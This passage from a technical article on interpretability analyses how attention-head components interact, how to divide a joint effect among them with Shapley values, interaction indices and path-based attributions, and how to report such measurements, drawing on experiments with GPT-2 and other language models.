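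$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |I| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\, \lVert\delta_B\rVert\, \max_z \lVert\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\rVert$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram. These derivatives measure how curved $\Psi$ is.

As a one-dimensional example, take $\Psi(z) = z^2$, start at $z' = 1$, and let the component add 2 and the bypass add 3. The interaction is $6^2 - 3^2 - 4^2 + 1^2 = 12$, which is the second derivative, 2, times the product of the two changes, 6. Halving both changes reduces the interaction to 3, a quarter of its size, whereas halving a small change reduces its marginal effect by only about half. Interaction therefore matters less when the two prompts are similar.

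This fits the rank correlations between adding and removing heads in GPT-2 small, which are 0.996 when one word changes but 0.509 when the second prompt of the two-name task has entirely new names. The distance between prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because the same prompts give a correlation of only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task where the model completes a range of years, the correlation is 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

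Choosing similar prompts suppresses the interaction, but it can also hide heads that matter. When the second prompt only swaps the two names, a name still repeats, so the outputs of the heads that detect the repetition change little. Ranking heads by removal then puts none of the four induction heads in the top 26, but one of them ranks second when the second prompt has no repeated name.

Models compiled from programs are a special case because their interaction effects are often negligible. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights and stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Researchers know which components matter in these models, so they use them to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs, and in 99 of them every interaction was below 0.00001. A method that succeeds on these programs may still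 fail on a trained language model, where interactions are common.

All of these measurements swap the outputs of whole heads or MLP layers, so applying them to queries, keys and values is an inference. The equation for the natural effect carries over because it is arithmetic on four numbers. The curvature bound does not carry over in the same form, because it assumes that the two changes are added in the residual stream, and routing and values multiply inside the head first. The small head, for example, has an interaction of 1.8 even though no nonlinear step follows it. If performance is a smooth function of, say, a query and the values, a similar formula does hold, and the interaction equals the averaged mixed second derivative with respect to both, times the two changes. That derivative includes the multiplication inside the head, so a compiled model with no interaction between its heads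 may still have plenty of interaction within them.

### Heads that look important in only one direction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the task with the two names. Performance is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Six heads illustrate the range, with their ranks in brackets:

| Head | Role | Effect of adding | Effect of removing | Interaction with the rest |
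|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

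The strongest name mover has an effect of 2.58 on its own, but removing it from the working model has an effect of only 0.29. Ranking heads by removal also places the backup heads too low. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th when heads are ranked by the effect of adding them, but between 15th and 128th when ranked by the effect of removing them.

Ranking by the pure effect, meaning the effect of adding a head, fails for a different group of heads, so neither ranking is a corrected version of the other. Nine heads detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. All nine are in the top 26 by removal, but only one is in the top 26 by the pure effect. Their output is useful only to the inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the inhibition heads also need the rest of the circuit.

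The averages also hide how much the effects vary. For 22 of the 26 heads in the documented circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean. An average interaction near zero could mean that there is no interaction, or that it is positive on some prompts and negative on others.

### Which heads are the partners

To find partners, Vaidyanathan and colleagues remove heads together. Their theorem on several components writes the loss from removing a set of components $C$ as

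$$F_{\text{full}} - F_{C\text{ removed}} = \sum_{M \in C} \text{effect of removing } M \; + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} X(T)$$

with one cross term $X(T)$ for each subset of two or more. For a pair, $X = -I$, so removing the small head's routing and values costs 3 + 4.8 − 1.8 = 6. For three components, the three-way cross term equals $+I_{qkv}$, and the pairwise terms use the full run's version of the third component.

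The results show that a head's total interaction with the rest of the model is weak evidence of how it interacts with a particular partner. All four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative totals. For three of them, removing the name movers changes their effect by at most 0.02, so their negative totals must come from other partners and not from duplicating the name movers. A different backup head has a total of only −0.07, but removing it lowers performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers are removed.

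Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowers a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and the eight documented backups together has an effect 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant head, so scoring heads one at a time in the intact model cannot distinguish the two.

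They therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and rank heads by how much the effect increases. A documented backup outranks another head in 94.1% of comparisons, against 66.5% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they remove other sets of three heads whose removal does similar damage, the figure falls to about 40%, which is worse than chance. So the method detects backups for the particular heads removed rather than a general response to damage.

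This result does not refute the finding that three of the backup heads hardly respond, because a high overall ranking does not require every backup to respond strongly. The interventions also differ. Gong and colleagues set a head's output to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace it with the output from a prompt with other names.

Interactions between groups of heads can also be large. Removing the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed, so the interaction between the two groups is +2.52.

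### What the sign can mean

A positive interaction usually means that the components are complementary, so each contributes more when the other is in place, as with the query and keys of the small head. In GPT-2, all 36 pairs of an inhibition head and a head that supplies it with information about the repeated name have a positive interaction, of up to 0.503. The formula subtracts the performance of the two mixed runs, so the interaction can also be positive if those runs fail because their vectors are incompatible.

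A negative interaction has at least two explanations. With *redundancy*, both components already perform the same function in the full run, and one would be enough. With *compensation*, the second component changes its behavior when the first is removed. The four performance figures may be the same in both cases.

Freezing a component can distinguish compensation from redundancy. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backup heads they had identified to their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell sharply. If the backups had already been supplying a redundant copy of the answer, freezing them would have done little harm. The repair depended on a change in their outputs, so it was compensation.

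Both readings assume that the components help performance, and for a harmful component the sign has the opposite meaning. The negative name movers push the model toward the wrong name, and they depend on the inhibition heads as the ordinary name movers do. Without the inhibition head in the table, the harm done by one negative name mover falls from 1.25 to 0.62. The interaction is −1.25 − (−0.62) = −0.63. This negative value reflects a dependency, although for helpful components it would indicate redundancy. The experimenter therefore needs all four performance figures, not just the interaction, to interpret the sign.

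### The scale on which performance is measured

The sign also depends on the metric. The table applies four measures to the same output $x$ of the small head, where $\sigma$ is the function $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$, which turns a score into a probability:

| Measure | Baseline | Routing added | Values added | Full | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 8 | +1.8 |
| $\ln x$ | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 0 |
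| $\sigma(x-3)$ | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| $\sigma(x-8)$ | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.50 | +0.45 |

The interaction vanishes on a log scale because this head's output is a weight times a value, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The full routing multiplies the output by 1.6 regardless of the values, and the full values multiply it by 2.5 regardless of the routing.

When measured on the probability $\sigma(x-3)$, the interaction is negative because adding the values alone already raises the probability to 0.88, which leaves little room for the routing to increase it. If the prompt is harder, so that the output has to be about 8 before the right answer becomes likely, either component alone barely raises the probability, and the interaction is +0.45.

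These differences do not mean that interaction is always an artefact. If each component has an effect when added alone, the interaction cannot be zero both for $F$ and for its logarithm. To have none on either scale, the runs would have to satisfy $F(1,1) = F(1,0) + F(0,1) - F(0,0)$ and $F(1,1)\,F(0,0) = F(1,0)\,F(0,1)$ at once. Combining the two gives

$$\big(F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big)\big(F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big) = 0$$

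so at least one component would have no effect. As *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* puts the general rule for medicine, when two factors both cause an outcome, one must modify the effect of the other on at least one of the two scales.

Some interactions survive a change of scale. If a component helps in one setting and hurts in another, no increasing function of performance can make the two effects equal. This holds exactly for a single prompt but only roughly for averages. The heads outside GPT-2's circuit show such a reversal, as does one backup head, which lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 after the name movers are removed. When both effects have the same sign, a claim about interaction should specify the scale. Accuracy is the appropriate scale for measuring how often a model answers correctly, but an interaction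 in accuracy may not reflect how the components combine inside the head.

### Which parts of a query and key interact

The score that a head computes before the softmax is a natural scale for the query and keys, because there their interaction is exactly a product. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to break the interaction down further. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few *features*. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that often has a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If feature $i$ has strength $\alpha_i$ and direction $u_i$ at the reading token, and feature $j$ has strength $\beta_j$ and direction $u_j$ at an earlier token, the score is, up to scaling,

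$$s = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\, \beta_j \left( u_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_j \right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term of the sum pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature, and is zero if either is absent. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions* and list them by size to explain why a head gives a token a high score.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The important heads combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features of the token "Sally", but only where selected heads use them to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This intervention changes only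 part of a key, so it is finer than swapping the whole vector.

When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaces "Aunt Sally", two products contribute independently to the score at "Sue". One pairs "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and the other pairs "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query with the same feature in the key. The mixed products, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. A single interaction effect for the query and keys would combine the two matches into one number.

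In another example, Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads gives "banana" a high score when the colour fits, and another group does when the colour doesn't fit. Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

QK attributions explain only the attention score. They don't automatically explain how tokens compete in the softmax, and they don't include the values, so they cannot be read as parts of a joint gain in performance. Compensation by other heads also affects intervention tests. In the "Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions, probably because later heads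 otherwise compensated for the change.

### Can interaction be ignored?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use interaction as a diagnostic. A large value indicates that a ranking of heads depends on the direction of the swap, and the sign provides some evidence about a head's role. They take this approach from epidemiology, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, objected to the habit of treating interaction as a nuisance.

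Zheng and Shi (2026) reach a more relaxed conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They studied why a model that has just read "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" becomes more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared three separate sets of heads that contribute to this error, found by searching over all kinds of relation, one family of relations, and a single relation. They zeroed the outputs of these heads in different combinations of sets and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose relative to that of the distracting one.

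They then fitted two regressions to the results. An additive model, with one coefficient for each set, had an $R^2$ of 0.572. Including all the interaction terms raised this only to 0.578, and the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.995. The increase was similarly small in Mistral-7B (0.523 to 0.528) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.553 to 0.560). Zheng and Shi conclude that the effects are well approximated by a sum.

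That is a fair conclusion about prediction, but the interaction is not small compared with the joint effect. The coefficients of the full model for Llama are:

| Sets of heads removed | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| All relations | 2.492 |
| One family | 0.735 |
| One relation | 0.886 |
| All relations and one family | 0.425 |
| All relations and one relation | 0.422 |
| One family and one relation | 0.085 |
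| All three | 0.079 |

The main effects and interaction terms together predict a rise of 5.12 when all three sets are removed. The four interaction terms account for 1.01 of this rise, or about 20%. They are positive because the sets overlap in the harm they do, so removing one set helps more once another has been removed.

A gain of 0.006 in $R^2$ is compatible with a share of 20% because $R^2$ depends on squared effects. When every combination occurs equally often, a component with an average effect of $\beta$ contributes $\beta^2/4$ to the variance, while the interaction of two components contributes only $I^2/16$. With Zheng and Shi's coefficients and a small correction for the three-way term, the three sets contribute 2.745 and all their interactions contribute 0.028. This is about 1% as much, and 1% of 0.572 is about 0.006, the gain they observed. Most of the variance that neither model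 explains presumably comes from differences between prompts and relations.

$R^2$ would be a misleading measure of interaction for the small head. The head's average effects are 2.1 for routing and 3.9 for values, which contribute 1.10 and 3.80 to the variance of the four outputs. The interaction of 1.8 contributes only 0.20. An additive model would therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.96, even though the interaction is 30% of the joint gain.

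*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to fit an additive model on some combinations of interventions, try it on others, and include interaction terms only if they reduce the remaining errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, an additive model of how interventions affect refusals reached an $R^2$ of 0.983 on new combinations, and adding pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement. In GPT-2 on the indirect object identification task, pairwise terms were needed, and the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers helped most among the three tested. Whether an additive model is good enough therefore depends on the language model and the behaviour.

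An experimenter who wants to predict the outcome of an intervention may be able to accept a small error, but one who wants to state how much of a joint gain is due to each component needs to know the interaction divided by that gain. None of these regressions measures that ratio for queries, keys and values, because their components are all larger parts of the model.

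## Dividing a joint gain into shares

Claims such as "routing accounts for 35% of the gain" give each component one percentage, and the percentages should add up to 100%. The small head's joint gain of 6 consists of 1.2 from adding the routing alone, 3 from adding the values alone, and an interaction of 1.8. Neither component produces the 1.8 by itself, so giving each one a single percentage requires a rule for dividing the interaction.

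The simplest rule credits the interaction to whichever component the experimenter swaps last. Swapping the routing first takes the output from 2 to 3.2 and then to 8, which gives routing 1.2 and values 4.8. Swapping the values first takes it from 2 to 5 and then to 8, which gives each of them 3. The steps always add up to 6, but routing gets 20% in one order and 50% in the other. The alternatives are to report the interaction separately or to split it:

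| Rule | Routing | Values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the component swapped last (values) | 1.2 (20%) | 4.8 (80%) | |
| Credit the component swapped last (routing) | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | |
| Report it separately | 1.2 (20%) | 3 (50%) | 1.8 (30%) |
| Split it equally | 2.1 (35%) | 3.9 (65%) | |

Changing inputs in a fixed order can give extreme results. For a product of three inputs that all change from 0 to 1, it credits the last input with the entire result, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows. Reporting the interaction separately avoids this and loses no information, but it doesn't determine how much of the gain is due to routing.

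### The Shapley share of two components

The equal split is the *Shapley share*, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns by cooperating. A component's share is its marginal effect averaged over all orders of swapping. With two components there are two orders:

$$\phi_r = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_v = \tfrac12\big[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big]$$

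For the small head, $\phi_r$ = (1.2 + 3)/2 = 2.1 and $\phi_v$ = (3 + 4.8)/2 = 3.9.

To see that the shares always add up to the joint gain, let $A = F(1,0) - F(0,0)$ and $B = F(0,1) - F(0,0)$ be the effects of adding each component. Removing a component has the same effect plus the interaction $I$, so

$$\phi_r = \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12(A + I) = A + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \phi_v = B + \tfrac12 I$$

and $\phi_r + \phi_v = A + B + I = F(1,1) - F(0,0)$. Each component gets its own effect and half the interaction. Wang and colleagues, who use this formula for routing and values, write that the shares sum to the gain "when effects are additive", but the proof does not need that condition.

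Suppose one term in a weighted sum changes, with its weight rising from 0.5 to 0.8 and its value from 4 to 10. Routing's share of the gain is the change in weight times the average of the old and new values, 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The value's share is the change in value times the average weight, 6 × 0.65 = 3.9. Kitagawa's decomposition of death rates averages in the same way.

The formula can also be written as

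$$\phi_r = \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,0) + F(1,0) - F(0,1)\big]$$

so the shares depend on the two mixed runs only through the difference between them. Suppose that incompatible vectors lower performance by 1 in both mixed runs. The shares stay at 2.1 and 3.9, while the interaction rises from 1.8 to 3.8. If the damage affects only the run with full values and baseline routing, the shares become 2.6 and 3.4. Shares are therefore more robust than the interaction to damage that affects both mixed runs equally, but not to damage in only one of them.

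### Three components

The query, keys and values can be swapped in six orders. Each row of the table shows how much the output changes when each component's turn comes:

| Order | Query | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, keys, values | 0 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Keys, query, values | 1.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Query, values, keys | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Values, query, keys | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Keys, values, query | 3 | 0 | 3 |
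| Values, keys, query | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Every row adds up to 6, so the averages do too. Collecting equal terms gives the formula for the query:

$$\begin{aligned}\phi_q = {}& \tfrac13\big[F(1,0,0) - F(0,0,0)\big] + \tfrac16\big[F(1,1,0) - F(0,1,0)\big] \\ &+ \tfrac16\big[F(1,0,1) - F(0,0,1)\big] + \tfrac13\big[F(1,1,1) - F(0,1,1)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The formulas for the keys and values have the same form. With $n$ components, the marginal effect of adding one to a set of $s$ others has the weight $s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$, which is the proportion of orders in which exactly those $s$ components come before the added one. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ runs, or 1,024 for ten components, so with many components researchers usually sample orders at random.

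*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret and divides each interaction equally among its members. The query has no effect of its own, so its share is half of its interaction of 1.2 with the keys plus a third of the three-way interaction of 1.8, or 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The values get their own effect of 3 plus a third of the three-way interaction, or 3 + 0.6 = 3.6.

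### Shares depend on the grouping

The values' share falls from 3.9 to 3.6 when routing counts as two components instead of one, even though the head and its runs are unchanged. The values still take part in a single interaction of 1.8, but it is now divided equally among three components instead of two. If the experimenter divided routing into nine pieces that work only together, the values' share would be 3 + 1.8/10 = 3.18.

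Splitting a component changes the shares when the new pieces interact as a group, as the query and keys do, but not when they simply add up. For example, if the values' change of 6 is the sum of two changes of 3, each has an interaction of 0.9 with the routing and gets half of it, so their combined share is still 3.9.

One remedy is to divide the gain in two stages, first between routing and values and then within routing. The query and keys then get 1.05 each, and the values' share stays at 3.9. This is the same as averaging only over the four orders in which the query and keys are adjacent. Sundararajan and Najmi object to such stagewise division because it depends on how a network arranges a calculation. For the product of three inputs, starting with the first two gives shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while starting with the last two gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing the gain directly gives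 1/3 each. The objection is weaker for an attention head, because the head combines the query and keys before it applies the weights to the values.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows a related problem: the shares of two features change when the analysis includes a redundant copy of one of them. Suppose a gain of 1 requires both A and B, so each has a share of 1/2. If the analysis also includes C, which can do the same job as B, A's share rises to 2/3 while B and C get 1/6 each. An attention head's share can therefore depend on whether the experimenter counts its partner's backup as a separate component.

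### What a share conceals

Heads that work in different ways can have identical shares. In the three heads below, the full routing moves attention from an even split to the second example, with weights that round to 0 and 1. Only the values of the two examples differ between the heads:

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline values | −3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 4 |
| Full values | 0 and 6 | −6 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
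| Baseline output | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Output with routing added | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Output with values added | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Full output | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Share of routing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of values | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Routing and values each get 50% of the gain in both heads, even though the effects are additive in Head A, where either component alone achieves half the gain, and neither component achieves anything alone in Head B. The shares would also be equal, at 3 and 3, in a third head with outputs of 0, 6, 6 and 6, where either component alone achieves the full gain. Changing only the routing to repair a failing prompt would achieve half the gain in Head A, none of it in Head B and all of it in the third head.

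In Head C, routing changes the output by 2 with either set of values, but its share is zero because it helps with the baseline values, where the second example has the higher value, and hurts with the full values, where the first does. The backup head in GPT-2 whose effect changes sign without the name movers is a similar case. If the name movers are treated as the only other component, the backup head's share is (−0.36 + 0.24)/2 = −0.06, which looks like almost no effect.

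Enouen and Liu generalize this limitation by proving that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions. Shapley values cannot distinguish components that depend on each other from components that duplicate each other. Enouen and Liu suggest checking whether an additive model can match the original's accuracy, and distrusting Shapley values if it can't. This check would probably miss the small head's interaction, because an additive model fits the head's four outputs closely.

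### The case from axioms

The main argument for Shapley shares is that they are the only division that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the joint gain (*efficiency*), a component that never changes performance must get nothing (*dummy*), and components with identical marginal effects must get equal shares (*symmetry*). If performance is the sum of two measures, each component's share must also be the sum of its shares under each measure (*additivity*).

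For two components, the proof takes a few lines. The small head's gains are the sum of three simpler patterns:

| Pattern | Gain from routing alone | Gain from values alone | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only routing matters | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Only values matter | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 3 | 6 |

The dummy and efficiency conditions assign the whole 1.2 to routing in the first row and the whole 3 to values in the second. In the third row the two components are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each 0.9. By additivity, each component's total is the sum of its shares across the rows, which is 2.1 for routing and 3.9 for values.

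Critics question additivity more than the other conditions. Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. Two results make it easier to accept. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaces it with the requirement that a component's share depend only on its own marginal effects, and obtains the same shares. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the conditions need to hold only for combinations of the given performance measure and its restrictions to some of the components. The three patterns in the table are such combinations. Additivity is also useful when performance is an average over prompts, because a component's share of the average gain is then the average of its shares on the individual prompts.

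The symmetry axiom requires the interaction to be split equally, because two components that are both necessary have the same marginal effects, but it does not explain why an equal split is right. Kumar and colleagues show that for a product of independent features with mean zero, every feature gets the same share, even if one is much larger than the others. The query and keys would get equal shares in any head where neither has an effect without the other, so their shares of 1.2 each are not evidence that they matter equally. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduces a variant that drops symmetry when the causal order is known and averages only over orders that respect it. This could suit components in different layers, but within a head neither the query nor the keys come first.

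### Objections to the runs that shares average

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness theorem guarantees less than it appears to, because it applies only after someone has chosen how to measure performance with some of the inputs absent. An analyst can retrain the model without those inputs, average over their likely values or replace them with values from a baseline, and each choice gives different shares. Swapping in activations from a baseline run corresponds to the last option, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley and prefer to averaging over likely values. The share credited to routing is therefore always relative to a particular baseline run, such as the uncontextualized run.

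The worry that mixed runs are unnatural applies here too, since six of the eight runs in the three-component formula are mixed. Kumar and colleagues make the same objection to baseline replacements. If a model was trained on data in which one feature is always the product of two others, replacing only that feature breaks the rule, and the model's response may be irrelevant to how it handles real data. They cite work on models built to discriminate on real inputs while behaving fairly on the artificial ones that the explanation method uses. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) likewise attributes misleading Shapley values to averaging over combinations that should not count. Leaving those combinations out would be reasonable, but the experimenter would need a way to identify them, and the usual formula no longer applies when runs are left out.

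*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero and that an irrelevant one can have a non-zero value. The paper defines relevance logically, so the proof doesn't transfer directly to swaps. If swapping a component doesn't change performance in any run, its share is zero. But a component that does change performance can also have a share of zero, as Head C shows.

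Kumar and colleagues also point out that a Shapley value usually does not predict the result of any action. For example, no single swap of the small head's routing changes the output by 2.1.

### Interaction indices

An alternative is to assign numbers to groups of components as well as to single ones. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derive such *interaction indices* from linearity, dummy and symmetry, with a further condition that links the indices of larger groups to those of smaller ones. The Shapley interaction index of two components is their interaction averaged over the settings of all the others, with weights that again come from the possible orders. With three components, both settings of the remaining one count equally:

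$$I^{\text{Sh}}_{qk} = \tfrac12 (1.2 + 3) = 2.1, \qquad I^{\text{Sh}}_{qv} = I^{\text{Sh}}_{kv} = \tfrac12 (0 + 1.8) = 0.9$$

The index for routing and values would be 0 in Head A, 6 in Head B and −4 in Head C, a difference that equal shares hide. But indices are averages too. An index of 0.9 for the query and values suggests that these two interact, but does not show that they do so only when the full keys are in place. Enouen and Liu prove a similar limit for a related family of indices, in which those that cover groups of up to $k$ components do not fully separate interactions among more than $k$. An experimenter who has all eight runs can report the separate terms, 3, 1.2 and 1.8, without averaging. Indices are more useful when there are too many components to list every term.

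Roubens and Grabisch's approach also covers the Banzhaf value, which weights all combinations of the other components equally instead of by the number of orders that produce them. For the small head, it assigns 1.05 each to the query and keys and 3.45 to the values. These add up to 5.55, not 6, so they are not shares of the gain.

### Moving gradually from baseline to full

An experimenter can also change all the components together in many small steps, instead of swapping each one in a single step. *Integrated gradients* add up each component's contribution along a straight line from the baseline to the full input. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if each component's change is cut into many small pieces and every piece counts as a separate component, the Shapley shares approach the integrated gradients as the pieces shrink. The idea comes from economics, where Aumann and Shapley (1968),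 in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended Shapley's solution to games in which no individual player has any special significance.

If the small head's query, key difference and second value move in a straight line from baseline to full, the values get about 3.65 and the routing gets 2.35, split equally between query and keys. If the attention weight and the value move in a straight line instead, the values get 3.9. So the method requires choosing a path instead of a grouping, and the theory doesn't determine which path is right.

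*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) extends integrated gradients to whole routes through a network. The method moves the input from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ along $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. At each step, it multiplies the local gradients along a route from input to output. Integrating these products over $\alpha$ gives the route's contribution. The contribution of a neuron or an attention head is the sum over all routes that pass through it, so different groupings of the same routes always give the same total.

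Their toy model has inputs $a$ and $b$, a unit $c = ab$ and the output $d = a + b - ab$. Each input acts on the output directly and also through $c$, which inhibits it. With a baseline of zero, the route from $a$ through $c$ contributes

$$\int_0^1 (-1)(\alpha b)(a)\, d\alpha = -\frac{ab}{2}$$

because the output falls by 1 for each unit of $c$, and $c$ rises by $\alpha b$ for each unit of $a$. Swapping the routes one at a time gives different results:

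| Route | Path contribution | Effect of removing | Effect of adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| $a \to c \to d$ | $-ab/2$ | $-ab$ | 0 |
| $b \to c \to d$ | $-ab/2$ | $-ab$ | 0 |
| $b \to d$ | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| Sum | $a + b - ab$ | $a + b - 2ab$ | $a + b$ |

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. The effects of removing each route sum to 0, the effects of adding each route sum to 2, and the path contributions sum to 1. The path contributions equal the Shapley shares here because the output is linear in each route's copy of its input. The softmax breaks this linearity, so the two methods give the values in the small head different shares, 3.65 and 3.6.

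Path contributions also show cancellation inside a component. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that is active on images of a 3 but contributes almost nothing to the score for "3", because the strong positive and negative contributions along its paths to that score nearly cancel.

Liu and colleagues also swapped the neuron's 100 strongest routes individually under 3,001 combinations of settings for the other neurons in its layer. The path contributions followed the swap effects closely, and the differences between the two were much smaller than many of the variations across settings. This supports using a path contribution as a summary, although a summary can leave out much of that variation. The experiments used image classifiers and a model of the retina, and did not separate queries, keys and values. In a language model, a straight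 line between two prompts would pass through mixtures of word embeddings that no text produces.

### What to report

A report on two components should give the performance in all four runs, or in all eight runs for three components. Readers can calculate every marginal effect, share and interaction from these results, but they cannot recover the results from the shares. The report should also list the marginal effects of adding and removing each component. If it includes Shapley shares, it should state the grouping, the baseline run and the scale of measurement, and give the interaction next to the shares.

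A share is hard to interpret without its uncertainty. Suppose accuracy is 40% in the baseline run, 43% with the routing added, 45% with the values added and 46% in the full run. Routing then gets 2 of the 6 percentage points, or 33%, and the interaction is −2 points. If each accuracy has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error is also 2 points for routing's share and 4 points for the interaction. A 95% interval for the share runs from about −2 to 6 points, so the data are compatible with routing slightly reducing accuracy or producing the entire gain. Reporting only "33%" leaves out this uncertainty, and such percentages become even less stable as the joint gain approaches zero.

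Using the same prompts in all conditions usually narrows these intervals. The experimenter can then estimate them by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random with replacement, recalculating every quantity from the runs on those prompts, and repeating this many times. Wang and colleagues use 1,000 such resamples for the 95% intervals on their attention weights. For shares and interactions, each resample has to keep a prompt's four results together, because treating them as independent would lose the benefit of using the same prompts.

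## An experiment that crosses routing with values

Wang and colleagues measured all four combinations of routing and values in real language models. Their baseline run is the uncontextualized run, in which the examples cannot attend to one another, and their full run is the model's normal, contextualized run. The joint gain is therefore how much a prompt's function vector improves when information can flow between the examples, and from the examples to the test input. The experiment follows up on an earlier study by two of the same researchers, which found that this information flow matters but did not determine whether it works through routing or values.

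### Examples exchange information first

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how information moves through few-shot prompts in Gemma 2 2B. They treated the prompt as a graph whose nodes are the example inputs, the example outputs, the separators and the test input. An edge from A to B means B can read information from A. To cut an edge, they replaced the keys and values that B reads at A, in every layer and head, with vectors from a prompt of random words. B can still attend to A, but it gets no information about the task from it.

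In the simplest circuit they tested, each example's output reads its own input, and the last token reads the outputs and the test input. No example reads another. They compared this circuit with the full model, and with a circuit in which each input and output also reads the corresponding part of the example before it. The accuracies are for prompts with ten examples:

| Task | Full model | No exchange between examples | Exchange between neighbours |
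|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
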